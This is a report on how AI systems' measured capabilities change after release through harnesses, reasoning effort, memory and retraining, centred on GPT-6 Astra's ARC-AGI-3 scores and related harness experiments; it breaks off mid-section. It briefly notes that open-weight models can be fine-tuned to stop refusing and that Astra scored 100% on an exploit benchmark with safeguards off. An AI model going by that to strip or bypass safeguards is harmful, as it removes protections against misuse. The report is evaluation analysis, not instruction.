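# How AI systems gain and lose capabilities after release, and what this means for claims of general intelligence

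## What is released and what can change afterwards

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an AI model called GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, the non-profit ARC Prize published two scores for it on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one piece of supporting software and 99.9% with another.

Most parts of an AI system of this kind can change after the developer has tested and released it. Some changes, such as a new tool, more time to work, a better way of keeping notes or further training, add capabilities. Others remove them, sometimes by accident. A test result from before release describes one arrangement of the parts. People who write safety policies, laws or definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human abilities) have to decide what they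 can still infer from such a result months later, when the arrangement is different.

### The parts of a system

The model is the central part of the system. A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. The procedure produces the next short piece of text, called a token, and repeats until the answer is complete. Training sets the weights, and they change afterwards only if someone trains the model further, so an ordinary conversation with a user does not alter them. Developers save copies of the model during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

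Weights on their own cannot open a web page or look up what happened yesterday. That requires a harness, which is ordinary software that feeds text to the model, runs the tools its output calls for, and stores notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long job the harness has to drop older material or summarise it (developers call the summarising "compaction"). OpenAI (2026) offers its own harness, Codex, to other firms as a managed service that handles running sessions, compaction and recovery. The harness also includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation.

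Training can make a model refuse certain requests, and this safeguard is stored in the model's weights. Classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse, run outside the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both layers of safeguards, plus a third that looks for abuse after it has happened.

The computing budget can also change. Current models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and a "reasoning effort" setting controls how long it is. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, testers write down a configuration for each model, with its name, reasoning level and token limits. Extra tools such as code execution stay off unless the configuration lists them. Any test measures one configuration, meaning one exact setting of all the parts. Even careful testers can fail to control one of those parts. The policy caps a run at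 $10,000, but the Astra runs that ARC Prize published cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each.

### From training to retirement

A developer first trains a model on a large body of data, then shapes how it answers in a stage called post-training. For OpenAI's reasoning models, this includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outcomes and the weights shift towards whatever produced them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, says the model learned through this training to try different strategies and correct mistakes before answering.

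Evaluation can overlap with training. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. A model at that level could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. On 28 August, six days before the public saw any version of Astra, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions, so the name already covered more than one set of weights. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level.

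OpenAI released the model in steps. Its staff got access first, after the model had passed required alignment tests and gone through an initial period of restricted use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that a limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users, cloud services and the API (the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to a model) to follow over the coming days. 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* reports that Business and Pro customers got access a day later, and subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan a few hours after that. Only a small group of testers could initially use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, so people were using different systems under the same name on the same day.

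Some developers publish a model's weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model in their own harness or train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot update or recall downloaded copies.

The phrase "before deployment" is therefore ambiguous. A test that OpenAI ran after its engineers had begun working with Astra, but before 3 September, came before deployment for ChatGPT subscribers and after it for the engineers. Anyone using the phrase needs to specify what was being released and to whom.

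Updates start almost immediately after release. On launch day, OpenAI said it would make a new, experimental way of keeping notes in Codex the default for Astra within weeks, and would loosen the cyber safeguards for some defensive users. On 29 September it launched "dots", always-on agents that follow up on work across email and messaging, each with a cloud computer and a browser. Dots run on Astra with a different harness and a new setting for how long they work, and OpenAI added an appendix to the system card with new tests for them. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a partly Filipino edition of its release notes, lists the next addition on 13 November, a wallet that lets a dot pay for purchases once the user approves them.

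A model's name is a poor guide to what was released or what has changed since. OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its style easier to read and removed canvas, a writing and coding tool, but kept the model's name. New weights or new standing instructions could each produce a change of style, and users see only the name. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had one version for the API and two ChatGPT products and a slightly different version for ordinary chat. The older models' scores in the Astra system card may also come from later versions than those OpenAI first launched. Programmers who need stability can request a dated snapshot, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, instead of a general name such as `chatgpt-4o-latest`.

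Snapshots also expire, and in *Deprecations* OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Retirement, like release, can happen in stages. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, then restored it after users complained. OpenAI (2026) later announced a second removal for 13 February 2026, with no change in the API. One dated API version of GPT-4o is due to shut down on 23 October 2026, eight months after that second removal.

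A developer can keep a model's weights after it stops offering the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One stated reason is to be able to offer past models again. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the company's full retirement process.

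### Capability, performance and generality

This report distinguishes between performance and capability, which are nearly interchangeable in everyday use. Performance is the score that one configuration gets on one task. Capability is the best performance that anyone could get from a given set of weights on that task, within a stated budget, by choosing the rest of the configuration well. The definition includes a budget because random guessing eventually solves most puzzles if attempts are unlimited and the answers can be checked. Generality is the range of different tasks on which a system reaches some chosen level, including tasks its developer never prepared it for.

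Nobody can measure capability directly, because nobody can try every set-up. OpenAI acknowledges this when it calls its risk evaluations a "lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that better prompts, longer runs, other harnesses or fine-tuning might draw out more. Fine-tuning differs from the others because it is further training and produces new weights. Strictly, any capability measured afterwards belongs to a descendant of the model that OpenAI tested.

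People arguing about what AI can do often confuse three questions: what a model's weights could do under the best set-up, what the product does today, and what the system could learn to do.

Astra's cyber skills show how much a product can differ from its underlying weights, in this case by design. With production safeguards off, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI launched refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. Whether Astra can attack software therefore depends on which version is meant. Some of the results OpenAI published before launch carry a note that they reflect special access, "not the default production configuration".

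A system's ability to learn is separate from what it can already do. It might fail at a task today and learn it within a week of practice, or do very well on everything in its training and learn nothing new in use. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire skills as efficiently as a human does.

### A notation for what changes

For a fixed test, write the score of a system as

*P*(*w*, *h*, *c*, *s*)

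where *w* is the weights, *h* the harness, *c* the inference compute (the computation spent when the model is in use, as opposed to in training) and *s* the stored state. Tools, system prompts, outside safeguards and the software that runs the model on the developer's machines all count as part of *h*. Refusals that come from training are in *w*. Each kind of later change then alters one argument, at least to begin with.

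| Argument | What it covers | A change after release |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | the numbers that training sets, trained-in refusals included | fine-tuning, or a new checkpoint under an old name |
| *h* | harness, tools, system prompt, outside safeguards | a payment tool, a stricter filter |
| *c* | reasoning effort, time limit, number of attempts | a lower default effort |
| *s* | notes, conversation history, saved memories | a month of accumulated notes |

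The notation also makes it easier to see when a comparison changes more than one variable. ARC Prize's two headline scores for Astra differ in *c* as well as *h*, because the better score came at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other, so the effort setting explains very little of the gap. In these terms, learning without further training means that *P* rises as experience changes *s* while the other three variables stay fixed.

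### Best shown and served performance

For fixed weights *w*, *B*(*t*) is the highest score anyone has obtained by date *t*, across all the harnesses, budgets and stored states tried. Because *B*(*t*) is a maximum over all attempts so far, a new attempt can raise it but cannot lower it. *B*(*t*) never exceeds the weights' capability, and the gap between them is the capability testers have not yet found.

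A customer instead gets *S*(*t*) = *P*(*w*, *h*, *c*, *s*), where the four arguments are whatever the developer is serving at time *t*. *S*(*t*) can go up or down.

The claim about *B*(*t*) is simple arithmetic, but it holds only while somebody keeps the weights and the test stays the same. Published scores are also an imperfect record of *B*(*t*). ARC Prize can remove a result if it finds that someone manipulated the test, and on 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of medical evaluations because it had misconfigured them. Chance affects the scores too. ARC Prize uses a single run for each setting rather than an average, and OpenAI's launch tables give the maximum score at any effort level. The highest of several noisy scores will usually overstate the model's performance slightly. Those tables are evidence about *B*, but OpenAI warns that production ChatGPT may give slightly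 different output from the set-up it tested.

For a fall in *S*, the best-documented case is in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code is the company's harness for programming work, and in March 2026 its users began to complain that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes of its own:

- On 4 March it cut the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking made the screen appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
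- On 26 March it shipped an update that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

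The weights did not cause the decline, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out, and programmers who used the same models through the API saw no change. In the notation, *c* fell first, then a fault in *h* threw away part of *s*, then *h* changed again. It is hard to say how much worse the product got overall, because the 3% is the only figure Anthropic gives for the damage, and it is self-reported and covers only the system prompt.

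The software that runs the weights can also fail. In August 2025, a faulty rollout of that software degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours before Anthropic rolled it back, according to a company notice relayed by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models.

Anthropic made Claude Code worse unintentionally. It tested the system prompt line internally for several weeks and found no regression on the evaluations it was running. Engineers found the 3% drop only after complaints led them to remove lines from the prompt one at a time and run a broader set of evaluations.

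## Changing the software around a fixed model

One of the three faults that Anthropic found in Claude Code, a bug that kept clearing old reasoning, changed only what the software showed the model on each turn. Every harness determines what the model sees, usually in ways its developers intended. During 2026, several groups changed the harness while keeping a model's weights fixed and measured the effect. The score changed by tens of percentage points on one benchmark, but results barely changed on some other work.

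### Between two calls to the model

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything it needs to know about a job already under way has to be in the text it receives, and the harness puts that text together each time. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's Codex does it:

1. The harness makes a list containing the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer (such as the current folder) and the user's request.
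2. It sends the list to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that prints a file.
3. If the model asked for a tool, the harness runs it and adds the request and the output to the end of the list.
4. It sends the longer list back to the model, and repeats until a final answer comes.

One request from a user can set off hundreds of these rounds, and the list grows with each.

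The harness can throw away the reasoning the model wrote before a reply or send it back with the next request. Developers call sending it back "retained reasoning". OpenAI treats its models' reasoning as proprietary, so Codex receives it in an encrypted form it cannot read and sends it back. OpenAI's servers then decrypt it for the model.

The context window is the limit on how much a model can take in at once. When the list outgrows it, the simplest remedy is truncation, where the harness deletes the oldest items. Compaction replaces the whole list with a shorter one. In early versions of Codex, the user typed a command, the model summarized the conversation, and the harness continued from the summary. Codex now compacts automatically past a set length, using an OpenAI service that returns a short list containing an encrypted item. Bolin writes that this item preserves the model's "latent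 understanding" of the conversation, but nobody outside OpenAI can read it to check. A harness can also store material in files, which take up no room in the window until the model opens them.

These choices also affect cost. If a new list begins with exactly the same items as the last one, the provider can reuse the computation it has already done, a technique called prompt caching. Deleting the oldest items changes the beginning of the list, so the provider can't reuse that computation.

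### What the ARC-AGI-3 games ask

Most of the evidence on harnesses comes from a benchmark that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small video games, designed to be unlike existing ones. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move, or selects a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the player must work out the rules and the goal from what happens on the screen. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

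Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the "semi-private" set, which it keeps unpublished but has to send through the companies' APIs. It reserves a further 55 for its competition.

The score rewards learning quickly. If a human tester with a strong but typical result finished a level in *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI gets

(*h*/*a*)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game the first carries one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A player who clears the first two levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores at most 20%.

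ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the public game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

This makes memory valuable. A model that worked out how a switch behaves on level two will need that knowledge on level five. If the harness has dropped it by then, the model must take more actions to rediscover it, and each action lowers the score.

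### The same weights at 13% and 38%

When the benchmark appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and said its official leaderboard would use no harness. Some software still had to pass the screen to the model and decide how much history to include, so the models were playing through a very plain harness.

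For a while, the scores seemed to reflect the abilities of the models themselves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces from two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol raised OpenAI's score on that set to 7.8%.

OpenAI's staff found even that score puzzlingly low for a model that had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

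OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. With the new settings, Sol finished all six levels of one public game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI ran this comparison on its own product and ended by recommending its own API. It changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered more. But ChatGPT and Codex already used these settings, and OpenAI trains its models with them on. Customers therefore had a better configuration than the one behind the published score, so *S*, the performance being served, was probably ahead of the public record of *B*, the best performance anyone had shown.

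Sol's new score was also easy to misuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 had played the semi-private games in the official harness, so both the games and the software differed from Sol's. It isn't clear which set of games is harder. The benchmark paper calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder. Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's claim better.

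### Astra in two harnesses

By the time GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, ARC Prize had decided to report two results. Its Standard harness sends back the screens and the model's visible replies, and leaves the model to write down anything it wants to remember. The Provider Adapter harness uses whatever memory features the model's developer supplies, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

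| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (score and rounded cost) | Provider Adapter (score and rounded cost) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% for $48,000 | 98.4% for $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% for $37,000 | 98.4% for $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |

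Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard column and almost none in the Adapter column. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. One explanation is that a model that can't see its earlier reasoning has to redo it on each turn, and a bigger budget helps. But the Adapter scores are too close to 100% for extra effort to make a visible difference, so they don't show that effort has stopped mattering. "Low" effort did worse than "none" in the Standard harness, but this may be chance, since each setting was run only once.

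The better runs also cost less. Across the public and semi-private games that both harnesses solved at the same effort, the Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Weak runs in the Standard harness cost the most, probably because a model that hasn't solved a game keeps playing until it reaches the action limit.

Astra still scored 62.7% with only its own notes to rely on. The replays show that it managed this by writing the notes in a terse shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of moves. The previous model, Sol, had scored 7.8% in the same harness. On the semi-private games, then, the new weights account for a gain of about 55 points and the change of harness for another 37. The split would probably be different if the harness were changed first, since Sol would also have gained from the better harness.

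ARC Prize's *Results* page doesn't show this split. As of 20 November 2026, it lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single column with no label for the harness. TNW notes that its launch coverage made the same comparison without a caveat. Newer entries include Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. A reader who relies on the column alone will credit the models with all the progress since July.

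### When forgetting matters

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) reports two experiments that test why the memory settings make such a difference, one with artificial tasks and one with the ARC games. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize tested this.

In the artificial tasks, a model works through a series of routine steps. Along the way it sees either a fact or clues from which it can work the fact out. Later it has to pick which of ten actions matches the fact, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time. In some versions the model can use a lookup action to see the fact again, which takes an extra step. In others the fact appears only once.

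Lencevicius, who works at Microsoft, ran 200 episodes of each kind on gpt-6-luna, a cheap reasoning model from OpenAI. One harness kept the full history. The other kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, by which point the fact had dropped out of view. He then repeated the test on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. For facts that the task showed outright, the successes out of 200 were:

| Model and harness | Fact can be looked up again | Fact cannot be looked up again |
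|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, full history | 200 | 200 |
| gpt-6-luna, recent turns only | 200 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, full history | 198 | 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, recent turns only | 200 | 0 |

A score of 15 out of 200 is about what guessing would produce. Haiku scored zero because it did not guess, so it didn't forget more than the other model did.

As Lencevicius acknowledges, the design guarantees that a model fails when it needs information that is gone. The middle column is more informative, because there the harness deleted the same fact without reducing the models' successes. The models noticed that they needed the fact and looked it up.

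A developer who truncates a model's conversation history to save money may end up paying more for a worse system. When gpt-6-luna had to look facts up, it used about 31% more tokens on the lookups and the final question combined. Over the whole episode, the truncating harness used fewer tokens than the full history but cost about four times as much, because deleting old turns broke the prompt caching. With full history, 94% of the input came from the cache, compared with 48% with truncation.

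Among other ways of preserving the fact, he tried adding a single sentence from ARC Prize's Standard harness, telling the model it could include any context to carry forward. This raised success on the unrecoverable facts from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model wrote the fact down in only 21.5% of the episodes, and it used the fact correctly in all of them. Lucky guesses roughly account for the remaining successes.

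Combining the sentence with compaction produced a 92% success rate for facts the model had worked out from clues, but only 43% for facts the task had simply shown it. The summaries and notes mostly kept the model's own conclusions and lost details it had merely seen. Lencevicius presents this as exploratory, but it suggests that compaction has a weakness because the model has to summarise before it knows which details it will need.

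The experiments used only toy tasks and two small models. Lencevicius wrote down his hypotheses before running the experiments. He reports that his analysis first labelled the main result "inconclusive" because a fitting routine had stopped too early, and that he fixed the code after seeing the data. The initial label probably doesn't matter much, because the gap between 200 successes in one cell and 15 in the other is so large.

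### Taking the gap apart

The second experiment starts from ARC Prize's Standard harness and turns it into the Provider Adapter one component at a time. The model is Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the scores are for four public games:

| Configuration | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: deletes old turns, invites notes | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summarises, invites notes | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
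| Summarises only | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summarises, sends back reasoning | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

The first and last setups are 63 points apart. Replacing deletion with a summary closes 86% of that gap. Removing the sentence that invites notes then reopens 43% of it, and sending back the model's reasoning closes the remaining 57%. These changes add up to 100% only because the second is negative, so the 86% can't be read as the share of the difference that summaries explain.

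The order of the steps also matters. The Adapter doesn't include the sentence inviting the model to take notes, so Lencevicius had to remove it at some point, and he never tested notes and retained reasoning together. With only summaries and notes, the model came within nine points of the Adapter's score. We don't know how much retained reasoning adds when a model already keeps good notes.

These results come from 16 runs, one for each game and configuration, and scores vary widely between runs of the same game. Lencevicius had to run FT09 twice in the Standard harness because the model was responding slowly, and the two attempts scored 58 and 18. The 57% share for retained reasoning depends on one replaced run. In the "summarises only" configuration, two attempts at FT09 ended in errors, the second with a score of 71.4. Lencevicius then raised the length limit on summaries, having already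 seen how far the second attempt got, and a third run scored 18.1. Counting the second attempt instead of the third would lower the share for retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. He also picked the four games partly because ARC Prize's own runs showed a large gap on them, so the average is weak evidence about the other 21.

I think the direction of the first step is reasonably secure. All four games improved when a summary replaced deletion, although the five-point gain on R11L is well within the noise. SB26 went from 5 to 100 and stayed there whatever else changed.

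ARC Prize's published runs of the same model on all 25 public games fit the idea that forgetting hurts performance mainly in later levels. On the first two levels, the Standard harness cleared 39 of the 47 levels it reached and the Adapter cleared 47 of 50. From the fourth level on, the Standard harness cleared 15 of 26 and the Adapter cleared 63 of 75. Lencevicius warns against relying on this comparison, because a run stops at the first level it fails, so the rates mostly reflect where each run ended.

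### A general harness on other work

If lost information hurts only when the model can't get it back, changing the harness should matter less in jobs where the important facts are in files. Prime Agent, an open-source harness from Prime Intellect, provides some evidence for this. It gives a model a Python session that stays open throughout the job, lets it start copies of itself as helpers, and stores its history, notes and reusable programs on disk.

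*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its harness raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 95.5%, but warns that the comparison doesn't isolate a causal effect of the harness. When the team ran the developers' own harnesses, they scored below the published results, so the paper uses the published scores as the reference. ARC Prize's official score for Claude Opus 5 was 30.16%, on the semi-private games. If that is the source of the 30%, the two scores also come from different games, since outside teams can play only the public ones.

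Karten and colleagues' test on nanoGPT is better controlled. The task is to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in as few training steps as possible. They gave it to three models, each in Prime Agent and in one alternative harness, and found that the choice of harness had little effect on the final records compared with the noise. The models did work differently in different harnesses. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code, but its record was not clearly better.

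The code and results of a nanoGPT run are in files that the model can reopen, whereas a half-understood game rule may exist only in its reasoning. That would explain why the harness mattered so much for the game and so little for nanoGPT, though nobody has tested this directly on these two tasks.

Karten and colleagues also compared harnesses on nine tasks involving long texts, instructions or programs. GLM-5.2 did better in Prime Agent than in a third-party harness on eight of the nine, and on one of them its score rose from 0.42 to 0.70. Claude Opus 5 was compared with its developer's own harness, Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex. Each did better in Prime Agent on six of the nine tasks, mostly by small margins and with no error bars. A developer's own harness is harder to beat, perhaps because the model has learned during training to work in it.

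### Harnesses built for the test

ARC Prize had already seen large gains from harnesses and had refused to count them. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

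The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the format didn't hold Opus 4.6 back, since the model could evidently read the screen and send valid moves. It also concludes that success with a harness that supplies the right strategy for some games is little evidence of how the model will handle a new one. Two games are a small sample, and they were chosen to illustrate an extreme, but the pattern is what one would expect if the harness had taken over much of the problem-solving from the model.

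ARC Prize has also entered its own harnesses on the public games. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", built with as much human insight as possible, at 95.3%. A month later it added OpenClaw, adapted for the games and given memory and code execution, at 5.2%. The two harnesses may have used different models, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the human insight helped.

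A specialised harness can still reveal unused abilities in old weights. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 400 public puzzles from ARC Prize's first benchmark. DeepSeek has since followed that model with its V4 models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The model solved 15.5% of the puzzles when asked for an answer in one go.

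They then built a harness in which five copies of the model study the examples and write down patterns. Other copies turn those patterns into short programs, which the harness runs on the examples to check whether they reproduce the known answers. If a program fails badly, the model can start new copies to look for a different rule. With this harness, the model solved 67.25% using the same weights.

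Better organisation explains only part of the 52-point gain. The harness cost $0.62 per puzzle, about 310 times the baseline's $0.002, so it also used more inference compute. It could submit two answers while the baseline could submit only one, although the second answer added less than three points in a simpler version of the harness. The baseline was also weak because Moghe and Chin had switched off the model's built-in thinking mode. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first raised the score to 30%. The puzzles are public, so some may have been in DeepSeek's training data, though that would apply to both conditions.

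Even so, two people at a university more than quadrupled the score these weights had achieved in a single plain call, without retraining them or getting help from DeepSeek. The harness is also built for this kind of puzzle. It checks programs against worked examples, which many tasks don't have.

### General settings and specific harnesses

In his reply to OpenAI's July report, François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, tried to define what help a model can legitimately receive. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that any API customer can switch on, provided they weren't developed for this benchmark. He admitted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought it tolerable if testers report the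 settings and the cost.

The distinction sorts the clear cases as he would want. Retained reasoning and compaction existed before OpenAI's report, programmers use them every day, and they contain nothing about the games. The Human Intelligence Harness is on the other side of the distinction by design.

It is harder to tell whether Prime Agent includes knowledge of the benchmark's format. The software is general, and Karten and colleagues say that the model constructs its own strategy. But they adapted the prompt for the games from PRO-LONG, a harness whose makers had helped ARC Prize probe the benchmark before launch. The answer depends on what is in the prompt. Neither a label such as "general-purpose" nor the intention to build a general harness can settle it. ARC Prize asked the researchers it hired for general harnesses, but the ones they built worked on some games and failed on others.

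ARC Prize's own Standard harness has a similar problem. Its prompt includes the sentence inviting the model to carry context forward because the harness discards everything else the model was thinking. In Lencevicius's runs, removing that sentence from a summarising harness lowered scores by 27 points on average, although most of the loss came from the replacement run on FT09. The wording has also changed. In April the published prompt said only that the model's whole reply would be carried to the next turn. Although the Standard harness treats every model identically, these conditions favour a model that happens to write thorough notes in its replies over one whose developer trained it to rely on retained reasoning.

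ARC Prize defends the shared interface because it allows a like-for-like comparison and because, in ARC Prize's view, a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI defends its own settings because they match what customers use. Both arguments are sound, and the choice of score depends on what the reader wants to know. The Adapter score is the one to use for judging what Codex can do on an unfamiliar task, but there is good reason to prefer the Standard score for judging how well a model copes when most of its working memory disappears.

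Chollet's line also covers only the harness, but a developer can train preparation for a benchmark into the model's weights. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this may have happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, deliberately or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A model trained on thousands of similar games could still benefit from that specialised preparation when tested with the plainest harness.

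Testing a harness on tasks its builders have never seen, preferably in another field, is more workable than asking why they built it. The Duke harness fails on the second game. Retained reasoning and compaction do well, since they helped Astra on unpublished games and are standard in programming. Prime Agent has mixed results, with a huge reported gain on the games and little or none on nanoGPT. Results on this test differ by degree, whereas Chollet wanted a boundary. The test also takes more work to apply, but it measures what the boundary was meant to protect.

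Any boundary between model and harness will also move. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harness research to end up behind the API, as step-by-step reasoning did. Researchers first elicited it from GPT-3 with prompts, and OpenAI later built it into o1. The official tests already allow for this, because a model may use its own tools behind the API, where testers can't see them. A leaderboard score listed under a model's name may therefore partly reflect a harness that only the provider can inspect or change.

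## Adding tools, prompts and computing at the time of use

A customer who can't change a model's weights can still give the model a calculator, reword the request, ask fifty times instead of once, or pay for it to work longer. In the notation above, these additions change *h* or *c* but not *w*. In 2023, a group of researchers asked how much extra training would produce the same improvement as each kind of addition. Testers in 2026 have more often plotted a model's score against the amount of computing it used.

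### Four additions to a fixed model

Language models are unreliable calculators because they produce digits the same way they produce any other text. If the harness can run code, the model only has to write one line of a program and copy the output. Tools also make possible some tasks that the model could not do at all without them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a chemistry system that connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to web search, code execution and a robot that handles liquids. The system could take an instruction as short as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", look up a procedure and write the code for the robot.

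A prompt can change how a model approaches a problem. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few solved examples that spell out every step, and the model then writes out its own steps. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, this improved the score of the 62-billion-weight version of Google's PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-weight version did.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and choosing among the answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

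1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, fifty independent attempts will include a correct answer 92% of the time, but the system still needs a way to identify it. AlphaCode, a programming system, ran its candidate programs on the example tests in each problem and discarded those that failed. A version with 300 million weights and a million samples per problem beat a version with 9 billion weights and a thousand samples. Where no such test exists, the software running the model can submit the most common answer. This "majority voting" fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer.

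Finally, the model can work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a practice network for simulated attacks called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

These additions overlap in practice. A chain-of-thought prompt changes the instructions, but it also makes the output up to ten times longer, so some of its benefit may come from the extra computing.

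### Converting gains into training compute

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a general knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit, and they chose the computing that a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it as follows:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the enhancement.
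2. Measure the performance *p*\* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The method assumes that the developer uses training compute as efficiently as possible. If a model is too large for the amount of data it learned from, its training compute will seem to improve performance less than it should.

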